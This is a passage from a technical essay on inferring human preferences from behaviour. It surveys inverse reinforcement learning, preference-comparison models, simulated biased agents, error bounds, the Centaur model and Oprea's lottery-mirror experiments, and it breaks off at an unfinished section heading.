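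Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. A student working towards an exam reads differently from somebody reading for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should predict many small details better. They accept that this is reasonable, but point to language modelling. Linguists expected models with grammatical trees to beat models that treated text as a plain sequence of words, but the sequence models predicted the next word better. Steinhardt and Evans explain that the tree matters only in uncommon sentences. The analogy shows that a model with a more faithful structure can fit the data worse. How often this happens with goals is an empirical question, and presumably depends on how many of the recorded choices the goal affects.

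The available data make the problem worse. Internet services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and a random one-day snapshot of the person in the example would show them doing the boring task 99 times out of 100. Even services that follow one user for years record only what happens online. They may have a record of every evening the student spent on course notes, but not of the exam or the job that followed. Steinhardt and Evans suggest, as one remedy, identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing which predictions those are before knowing the reward.

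### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation in which the person cares about the goal but keeps putting it off. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The task is to infer R from her actions. A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on day 1 if R were worth the effort, and otherwise never. The simulated Alice waits until the last possible day.

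The first model assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The second also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight on a good or bad outcome drops sharply over a short delay and more slowly after that. A common form divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, an hour of drudgery counts in full today but only half if it is put off until tomorrow, while a reward some weeks away has nearly the same value whether she works today or tomorrow. So each day she prefers to work the next day instead, until she reaches the last possible day.

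After Alice has waited six days, the optimal-plus-noise model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she writes it on day 9, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before day 1. The discounting model never assigns a high probability to R being less than 1.

A rough calculation explains the jump. Someone who didn't care about the paper would almost certainly wait six days in a row, whereas someone choosing by coin toss would do so one time in 64, so six days of waiting strongly favour indifference. But an indifferent person whose choices had little noise would almost never start work on day 9. The first model can therefore fit Alice's choices only by treating them as close to random. Random choices contain hardly any information about R, so after nine days of observation the analyst has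 learned almost nothing about what she wants.

The second model does better because its designers gave it the right kind of bias, but even that may not be enough to identify the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a construction that a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a person counts a benefit ten days away at half its value. Adding 10 to the reward for an immediate option and 20 to the reward for an option ten days away doesn't change the person's behaviour, because both additions are worth 10 to them today. But if the delay shouldn't count against the later option, that option has improved by 10 relative to the other. Even an analyst who knows exactly how the person discounts can't tell from the behaviour which rewards are the true ones.

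### What a judgement between two clips expresses

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. To learn a reward from the answers, they need a rule that relates the answers to the reward. The standard rule applies the softmax formula to each clip's *partial return*, the total reward earned during the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, the one that loses less value compared with the best possible behaviour.

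In one example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard rule predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would surely pick the first. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the partial-return and regret rules agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic outcomes. Short clips usually don't meet these conditions.

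The partial-return rule also leaves an important part of the reward undetermined. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preference. Rewards of −1 and +1 per step therefore explain the answers equally well, but switching from −1 to +1 reverses the goal of the task, since the best plan is then to wander forever and never arrive.

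Knox and colleagues compared the rules on human judgements by teaching people to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each road surface had its own cost. The instructions stated these values, so the researchers knew what the participants were supposed to want. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On held-out answers, the average loss (negative log-likelihood) was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the two rules typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 54% and 57%.

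This small advantage in fit came with better recovery. With fewer than about a hundred comparisons, the regret rule produced a reward that led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return rule did, though both rules always did so with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return rule's performance, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

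*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a sequel, examines why the partial-return rule nevertheless works so well in practice. If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is how far each action falls short of the best one available, so the best action in any situation scores 0 and the others score below 0. The wrong assumption about human judgement can therefore be harmless. An agent that treats these scores as rewards will still take the best action each time, because no other choice can earn more than 0 in the long run.

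Treating the scores as rewards is no longer harmless when the scores contain small errors. Suppose the algorithm learns +0.1 instead of 0 for each of the four turns that take the van around a block. A full circle then earns 0.4, and a van that maximises the total will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the van tends to end the trip, even when carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues compared treating the scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on small simulated tasks. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, brought the highest scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

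Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because developers treat each answer as a separate task and optimise its score alone. Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure is then the same whether the score is called a reward or an advantage. The distinction matters when developers add up the scores over a whole conversation or use them in a different environment. For example, a left turn has an advantage of 0 only while turning left is the best way to go. If the road closed, a van relying on the old advantages would still turn left, whereas one with the true reward could plan another route.

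### Small average error, large loss

A reward estimate that is nearly right across the record can still lead to bad decisions, because an option that is rare in the record may be chosen often once someone acts on the estimate. Suppose a travel assistant has learned a client's taste in hotels from 10,000 bookings by similar people. It rates every hotel correctly except one with windowless rooms, which accounts for 10 of the bookings. That hotel is worth −1 to the client, but the assistant estimates it at 4. The best of the other hotels is worth 2. The average error over the record is only 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, yet the assistant books the windowless hotel every time, and the client loses 3 per trip compared with staying at the best hotel.

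For a single choice like this one, it is easy to say how bad things can get. Let ε be the average size of the error over the record, and let d be the share of the record taken up by the rarest option. The regret can't exceed the error on the option that the assistant picks plus the error on the option that is really best, and the two together can't exceed ε/d. So

regret ≤ ε/d

Here the limit is 0.005/0.001 = 5, and the actual regret is 3. For a given record, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however low, the limit is too high to be useful if some option is rare enough. The assistant picks the option with the highest estimate, and the most overrated options are the most likely to have it, so ending up with such an option isn't just bad luck.

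Errors can also add up over a sequence of decisions, as they do for the circling van. Hong and colleagues decline to bound the loss from acting on a learned reward because some environments amplify tiny differences between the learned and true rewards. No bound is possible without knowing where someone will use the reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward harder often raised the true reward at first, then lowered it beyond some critical point. This suggests that an assistant can benefit from an imperfect estimate if it doesn't optimise too hard, although finding the critical point requires some knowledge of the true reward.

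Reward models are usually tested for accuracy, which depends only on whether they rank pairs of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the answers nearly equal scores, so a much less accurate one can lead to faster improvement. It also notes that more accurate models are usually less prone to the kind of over-optimisation that Karwowski and colleagues describe.

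### Why this is not overfitting

A model overfits when it fits the noise in a small sample. Testing on held-out data reveals this, and training on more data fixes it. Steinhardt distinguishes misspecification from overfitting with the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 for x between 2 and 3. More points from either range would give the same slope.

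More data would not correct the error in most of the cases here either. With ten thousand more mornings, the model would estimate the commuter's 60% very precisely and still rank the old office first. More days at the café would make the estimated effect of the tables more certain. Steinhardt and Evans expect a longer deadline to widen the gap between the two models in Alice's case. The windowless hotel is a partial exception, since more bookings there could correct its rating, but the extra data would have to come from places customers seldom choose.

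When learning preferences, a learner can keep relaxing its assumptions until it reaches the universal logit, which fits the commuter's behaviour perfectly and still ranks the old office first. One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a straight line to curved data, but would try a quadratic and then other families until one fit. This is right for curves, because the points show the bend, but the search for a better fit has no such natural end with preferences.

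## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

Unlike a shop's records, a simulation includes the true preferences. A researcher programs an artificial agent with a known reward function and bias, records its behavior, and gives the record to models that have to infer the reward. The researcher can then score each model separately on how well it predicts the agent's further choices and on how close its estimate comes to the programmed reward. The procrastinating Alice was a small example of this.

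Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they used simulations rather than people. Researchers can't assign a person a bias, and real people have mixtures of biases, some of them undiscovered. Researchers also can't check whether the reward they infer is correct. They could ask participants what they want, but interpreting the answers also requires assumptions about errors, and researchers couldn't tell from the data if those assumptions were wrong.

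### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues build their biased agents from the *Bellman equation*, which defines how much a situation s is worth to a rational agent:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r(s, a, s′) + βV(s′)]

The agent picks the action a with the highest expected total of the immediate reward r and the discounted value of the next situation s′. Changing one part of this calculation at a time produces different biases.

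| Part of the calculation | Biases that come from changing it |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Softmax noise |
| The chance of each outcome | Optimism, pessimism, illusion of control |
| The size of each reward | Loss aversion, with diminishing sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring mostly about the single best moment |
| The weight on the future | A low discount factor, looking only a few steps ahead, hyperbolic discounting |

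Their main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The reward could take 64 forms. An observer watched the agent for 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to give each of the 64 rewards a probability. The recovery score was the negative log of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 as equally likely would score ln 64, or about 4.2.

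When the agent had a systematic bias and the observer assumed softmax noise, Chan and colleagues found that inferring the reward from the agent's behaviour could score worse than ignoring the behaviour. This can happen because the wrong assumption makes the observer confident in the wrong reward. In a second environment, a small grid with holes to avoid, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for it to consider. An observer who assumes softmax noise concludes that the far reward can't be much larger than the near one. But the score penalises confident errors heavily, so scoring worse doesn't prove that acting on the estimate would be worse than acting on a guess.

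In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax noise. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming softmax noise, both when the observer assumed a low discount factor but the agent looked only a few steps ahead, and when the observer assumed a limited look-ahead but the agent had a low discount factor. This is encouraging for building error models, because psychologists often know roughly what kind of error people make in a task without knowing its size.

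### What biased choices reveal

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that some biased agents are easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. In the random environments, given enough data, an observer who knew an agent's bias exactly learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion. The observer learned most from a strongly optimistic agent.

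A rational agent often does the same thing under different rewards. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which value is right. A softmax agent with σ = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the frequency reveals the value. Chan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the rational agent reveals nothing about the reward and the softmax agent reveals everything. But the observer has to know σ, because halving it has the same effect as doubling the rewards.

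Their driving simulation is more realistic. A car wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Guessing would give the true weight a probability of 25%, for a score of 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer scored 1.383, hardly better than guessing. The score was 0.824 with five steps and 0.690 with three, which correspond to typical probabilities of 44% and 50% on the true weight. All the far-sighted drivers merged, whatever their weight on speed, whereas the short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road.

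The observer knew the planning horizon exactly. Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it in this way, though not to do better than assuming softmax choices. A second method of inference returned a single best estimate of the reward. Its estimate was closest to the true reward for the driver who planned three steps ahead, with a similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.940 for the driver who planned five. But optimising the estimate for the three-step driver earned 94% of the best possible return, while optimising the estimate for the five-step driver earned 98%.

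*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that good behaviour also reveals little about the preferences of agents who are still learning. It considers a *no-regret learner*, one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An observer who sees only the learner's actions can easily find the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, always recommending the learner's last action gives a total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. For example, someone who orders the same dish every night from the start is a no-regret learner whether they prefer that dish or are indifferent to the whole menu.

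If the learner chooses by the softmax rule and their reward estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover much more by taking the log of how often the learner has chosen each action. If the learner's accumulated error after T rounds grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log T / T). The proof also requires the observer to know σ and the sum of all the rewards, and the guarantee is weak when the learner rarely picks some action. Convergence on the truth is the most demanding assumption. The bandit player studied by Biechy and colleagues violates it, because the player misreads a fixed share of the results and so settles on the wrong values.

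### Learning the bias along with the reward

An observer who doesn't know the bias might try to learn it from the behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They used a neural network as the planner so that it could fit whatever bias appeared in the data, and tested it on simulated agents moving around grids. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that fitting the planner and the reward together could produce almost any pair, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that the agent plans the same way across many tasks with different rewards, and each adds one more assumption.

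One algorithm assumes the observer knows the true reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The other algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate an optimal one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour. Starting from a rational planner keeps the search away from pairs of planner and rewards such as one in which the agent dislikes everything it does.

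Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Chan and colleagues likewise describe the benefit as very limited and note that Shah and colleagues blamed the brittleness of the network. Better networks might reduce the loss, but the assumptions would still be needed. Knowing the reward in some tasks is realistic when an experimenter can set it, for example by paying participants. The observer must then assume that people make the same errors when the experimenter does not set the reward.

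Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study a version of the first case, in which the reward is known and only the bias is unknown. Their simulated drivers cross a grid with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and each driver has a tendency to notice or overlook each kind of object. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, estimates from 125 recorded trips per driver were accurate for ice and cones but much less so for parked cars. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car, as many as they earn for reaching the goal, so nearly every driver attends to parked cars whatever their tendency, and their behaviour contains little information about that tendency. The error hardly affects predictions in these scenes, but it could if the penalty for a collision changed.

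They also fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model to the behaviour of drivers who overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the amount of noise and the discount factor. The model still fitted badly. The drivers used two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly used one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The poor fit was useful because it exposed the model's wrong assumption, which a reward free to vary with every situation and action could have hidden.

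In a more realistic simulator with traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, Banerjee and colleagues recovered three attention biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per agent. They had chosen the list of possible biases in advance, and the simulated drivers had no others.

### When a better error model guarantees a better estimate

Hong and colleagues prove two theorems about how errors in the human model affect the estimated reward. The more encouraging one, which limits the error in the estimated reward by the error in the human model, is the strongest theoretical support for improving models of human behaviour. The other shows that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inference, as in the following example. An agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its reward has a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, with higher values of θ favouring higher numbers. The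 observer assumes softmax noise. The real agent has θ near 0 and follows the softmax rule almost everywhere, but it overvalues the numbers in a tiny interval at the very top by a factor of a billion. If the observer sees a single choice from that interval, the estimate of θ is close to 1 even though the true value is near 0.

The range can be so narrow that the agent behaves almost exactly as the assumed model predicts. Each number in the range is more likely to be chosen than any number outside it, but the agent rarely picks from the range, so the data set is "likely" only in a technical sense.

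To state the encouraging theorem exactly, let π*(a | s; θ) be the probability that the person takes action a in situation s when the reward parameters are θ, and let π̃ be the model's version of it. Write θ* for the true parameters and θ̃ for the maximum likelihood estimate under the model. Hong and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Identifiability.** If the analyst fitted the *correct* human model π* to the data, the true parameters θ* would be the unique best fit.
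- **Strong log-concavity.** There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every situation, every action and any two sets of parameters θ and θ′,

 log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

 for both π = π* and π = π̃. In other words, the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, and c is the least amount of curvature.

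Then, averaging over data sets that the person generates,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The expectation on the right weights each situation by how often the person encounters it, so the model's errors in rare situations have little effect on the expectation.

With unlimited data, the model's average log-likelihood at the true reward falls short of a perfect fit by the divergence on the right. The estimated reward fits at least as well as the true one but no better than a perfect fit, so its advantage is at most that divergence. If the true parameters are a distance d from the estimated ones, log-concavity implies that their average log-likelihood is lower by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. In this limit, only the assumed model has to be log-concave.

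The hasty person at the screen, who values B above A by 0.5, illustrates the bound. An analyst who ignores the pull of 1.35 towards the top infers that A is better by 0.85, a squared error of 1.8. If the analyst knows that the gap between A and B is at most 1 in either direction, then c is 0.197, the divergence is 0.213, and the squared error can be at most 2.2. Another analyst allows for a pull of 1, which is still too small, and infers that B is better by 0.15. The squared error drops to 0.12 and the bound to 0.25. Both analysts fit the record perfectly, but the second has a better estimate because their error model is more accurate.

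The theorem offers limited reassurance. Log-concavity can fail even in a small task. In Hong and colleagues' example, a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so the same move supports two separate ranges of rewards. Even where the condition holds, c can be tiny. For a softmax choice between two options, the curvature is P(A) × P(B), which shrinks as choices become more predictable. If the gap between A and B could be as large as 5, the bound in the screen example would be about thirty times looser. The theorem also only lowers an upper bound on the error, so it does not establish Hong and colleagues' claim that refining the human model will "monotonically improve" the reward. The error can still rise from one refinement to the next while the bound falls.

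They also bound the divergence by the size of particular biases, such as misjudging how often a move goes wrong. These bounds can be extremely loose. In their grid environments, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a total error of 0.1 in the believed probabilities gives a bound of 7,500, while the divergence in the screen example was 0.213. The simulations are therefore more informative than the formulas. In three grids, the simulated agents either underestimated how often their moves went astray or put too little weight on the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they misjudged the effect of thrust or were still learning to play. The error in the reward rose with the divergence in all of these tests, and there was no sign that a small error in the human model caused a disastrous estimate.

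### Contests that the wrong model wins

Analysts usually can't calculate the divergence at the true reward, so they pick the model that best predicts held-out choices. A *model-recovery* study tests this method by generating data from each candidate model in turn and checking whether the method picks the model that generated the data.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a very large study of this kind, though it concerns how people perceive objects rather than what they prefer. People had looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to the internal representations of each of 20 image-recognition networks, so that similarities between the transformed representations predicted 4.5 million of these judgements. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements,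 with as much randomness as people show, and refitted all 20 networks from scratch to each artificial data set.

With a few thousand training judgements, the network that generated the data was the best predictor less than 20% of the time. This rose to just under half the time at most with 100,000 judgements, and was still below 80% with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The errors were also systematic, as one network was repeatedly the best predictor of data that others had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable parameters did not help. A less flexible transformation made the generating network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted the human judgements less well. Avitan and Golan therefore warn that choosing an analysis purely for its predictive accuracy tends to make models harder to tell apart. The percentages depend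 on this set of networks and may not apply to models of preference, but the cause probably does, since any model that can adjust enough to fit another model's choices will be hard to distinguish from it.

A model can also predict choices well while relying on the wrong information. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who repeatedly chose among four slot machines with drifting payouts. Each player's choices depended on what they had learned about the payouts, with weight w, and on a habit of repeating or avoiding their last choice, with weight 1 − w. Xie trained several models to predict the choices, then replaced each player's past payouts with another player's while leaving the past choices unchanged. If a model had captured how the player used payouts, its predictions should have changed in the same way as the player's own choice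 probabilities.

The table gives the results for players with w = 1, who have no habit. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, and guessing would give a loss of 1.386. The response error measures how much the change in a model's predictions differs from the change in the player's true choice probabilities.

| Model | Loss on unseen choices | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| The player's actual rule | 0.356 | 0 |
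| Llama 3.1, a large language model, fine-tuned | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU, a small recurrent neural network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple reward-learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple model predicted choices worst, but its loss changed most like that of the player's actual rule when the payouts were replaced. Replacing them raised the actual rule's loss by 2.067 and the transformer's by only 0.084. A researcher relying on the transformer would conclude that these players hardly cared about payouts, when payouts were all they responded to. The networks can predict well without using the payouts much because a player tends to stay with a machine that has been paying, so the past choices already carry much of the same information.

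In a second task, where players searched a grid for high payouts, Llama beat the simple model on both measures, so the trade-off between prediction and understanding isn't general. Xie concludes that the response has to be tested separately, whichever model predicts best.

Xie's study also contains a *parameter-recovery* test, which checks whether fitting a model of the right form recovers the true parameter values. Xie fitted the correct type of rule to the first 150 choices of each slot-machine player. When the true weight on payouts was 0.1, the weights that fitted almost equally well (within one unit of log-likelihood) spanned 0.44 on average. When the true weight was 0.5 or more, they spanned about 0.08. So for some players, even the right model can leave it unclear whether they are driven mostly by habit or give payouts considerable weight.

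Some studies describe prediction as recovery. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, ask how well four machine-learning methods recover five known choice rules. The rules include adding up weighted attributes, preferring whatever is closest to an ideal, and choosing by the most important attribute that differs noticeably. No method was best for every rule. The main score was the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards assigning high probability to the observed choices and penalises extra parameters, but doesn't compare the estimated utilities with the true ones.

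In one of their secondary results, the main score improved by 24% to 41% for agents who add up weighted attributes as the number of attributes rose from 2 to 15, but the predicted probabilities moved further from the agents' true choice probabilities. This is probably because more attributes produce larger differences in total utility, which makes choices easier to guess even with a worse model of the agent.

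### From simulated agents to people

If a method fails on simulated agents, when data are plentiful and the researcher has chosen the bias, there is little reason to trust it with people. Success shows that the method works if people have the simulated bias, but a simulation can't show that they do. Chan and colleagues' simulated drivers are short-sighted in one fixed way, Banerjee and colleagues' decide only once what to notice, and neither simulation includes fatigue or changing preferences.

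Cao, Nock and Davis also tested their methods on 822 survey participants who chose between energy policies. The generalized additive model, which adds up a flexible curve for each attribute, had performed best on three of the five rules in simulations with few training choices, but it performed worst on the real participants. This is weak evidence against the method because each participant made only 16 choices, ten of which were used for training. The result does suggest that the participants were not simply following the rules on which the method had done best.

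Hong and colleagues came closest to testing recovery on real behaviour. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then took a near-optimal model of the player and gradually blended in the imitation network. As the blend moved closer to the imitation network, the estimate of where the player was trying to land became more accurate.

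This is evidence that the encouraging theorem applies beyond invented biases. But the network that imitated the players also served as the "true" human in the test, and the blend moved directly towards it, whereas real improvements to an error model may fix one mistake and introduce another. Hong and colleagues could score the estimates only because the game, not the players, determined where the landing pad was.

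## Laboratory experiments that separate errors from tastes

Machine-learning models now predict choices in psychology experiments better than psychologists' own theories do. In a 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues, which used nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, neural networks trained on people's choices predicted better than the leading theories of risky choice. Newer models cover many kinds of decision at once. These models don't show which choices were errors, so some experimenters have designed tasks in which errors and tastes should lead to different behaviour.

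### Predicting choices across many tasks

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people. Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The average loss (negative log-likelihood) per response was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means they typically assigned probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively, to the participant's response. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

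Centaur also did well when the task changed. One experiment in the training data used a story about spaceships looking for treasure. When a new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the cognitive model. Another test used a game with three options, while the training data included games of this kind only with other numbers of options. Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the cognitive model and 1.10 for guessing. The comparison somewhat favors Centaur, because Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur reads a participant's earlier choices and can adapt to them.

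Those earlier choices may explain much of Centaur's accuracy. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition* (2025) tested Centaur on four of the tasks it predicts best, after removing parts of the text. It still beat the cognitive models on all four without the instructions, and on two with only the sequence of choices. In a third version, the instructions said to answer J every time. A model that followed them would have predicted J throughout, but Centaur still predicted people's real answers better than the cognitive models did. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already found that it did well when the instructions lacked crucial information. Centaur does make some use of the task description, since it predicted better with the full text. But like the networks in Xie's slot-machine simulations, it can apparently predict many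 choices from patterns such as repetition or alternation.

Other critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. In Science (2025), some pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behavior successfully does not imply explaining it. Fixing these problems would make Centaur a better model of the mind, but even a model that reproduced human behavior perfectly would not separate tastes from errors, and Binz and colleagues don't claim that Centaur does.

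A model of this kind can still help researchers build an error model. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They started with a simple rule: pick the product with more positive ratings, and let the most reliable expert break ties. Then they looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, the participant sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two considerations fitted about as well as Centaur and was much easier to interpret. It remains unclear whether people count the ratings out of laziness or because they sensibly distrust single experts.

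Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, comes closer to claims about preferences. His data come from 1,000 American adults who completed 26 *multiple price lists*. In a typical list, each row offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount that rises from row to row. The row where the person switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the lottery is worth to them. Other lists covered delayed payments, losses, buying and selling, and sharing money.

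Aguiar used TabFM, a Google model trained on artificial tables, without retraining it. He hid a person's choices in one domain and had the model predict them from that person's other choices and 100 other people's answers to the hidden lists. For 100 held-out participants, the average error was 3.5 rows, compared with 4.3 for always predicting the median answer. The advantage disappeared when he shuffled the visible choices between people, so the model was using information about the individual. In a second test that hid only one list at a time, the model's predictions were within two rows of the actual answer 70% of the time. Leaving out age, education, test scores and other personal details hardly changed this result.

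Aguiar then showed that a single utility function, applied to TabFM's internal representation, kept 85% of the model's improvement over the median. The word "utility" needs care here. The function is

V = −|s − μ|

where s is the share of rows on which the person takes the first option and μ is the share that the model predicts for them. Utility is therefore highest for the response closest to the predicted one. Suppose someone asks $8 to sell a lottery ticket but would pay only $5 for the same ticket. If the model predicts both answers, both get the highest utility, even if the person misread one of the questions. Aguiar does not use predictive success to decide what produced the choices, and writes that the representation "may encode attention, cognition, framing, or preference". He also points out that welfare comparisons on new menus would require the representation to stay stable.

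### Lotteries without the risk

People tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. With losses, they tend to avoid the gamble when the chance of losing is small and accept it when the chance is large. Economists call this the *fourfold pattern*. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, accounts for it with *probability weighting*, meaning that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The theory also includes *loss aversion*, a greater weight on losses than on equal gains. Economists disagree about whether these weights are tastes or errors.

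*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compares lotteries with riskless versions of them. Each lottery is described as 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might hold $25 each and 10 might hold nothing. In the lottery, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls the *deterministic mirror*, it opens all the boxes and pays the average, which is $22.50. The two look almost the same on screen and take similar work to evaluate. A dislike of risk could lead someone to value the lottery at $18, but valuing the mirror at $18 is a mistake because it pays $22.50 for certain.

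In the main experiment, 184 online participants each valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. The fourfold pattern appeared in both and was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The median difference between a person's valuations of a lottery and its mirror was zero on every task.

Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Suppose half the boxes hold $14 and the other half hold −$10. Many people would turn down the lottery, perhaps because they hate losing. The mirror pays $2 for certain, so someone who turns it down gives up $2 to avoid a loss that can't happen.

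Oprea relies mainly on the link between people's answers in lotteries and in mirrors. Those who showed the pattern strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. He classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors and only 14% as showing it in lotteries alone. If the pattern came from attitudes to risk, everyone should show it in lotteries alone. The pattern was also stronger among people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or did badly on short reasoning puzzles. Using four boxes instead of 100, which makes the arithmetic easier, had little effect. Oprea suspects that many people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and guess a reasonable figure.

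Suppose a person values the 90% chance of $25 at $18. If utility is proportional to money, the fitted weight on that 90% is 18/25, or 0.72. If this weight reflects a taste, the person would give up as much as $4.50 on average to avoid the risk, and an assistant relying on it would swap the lottery for a sure $19. But if the person also values the mirror at $18, the same weight fits that answer equally well. At least in that case, the weight can't reflect a taste for risk, because the mirror involves none, and swapping the mirror for $19 would cost the person $3.50 for certain.

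Oprea concludes only that lottery valuations are unlikely to reveal risk preferences reliably, not that people have no such preferences. The overlap also depends on who takes part. Among students who had more training and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

### The dispute over the mirrors

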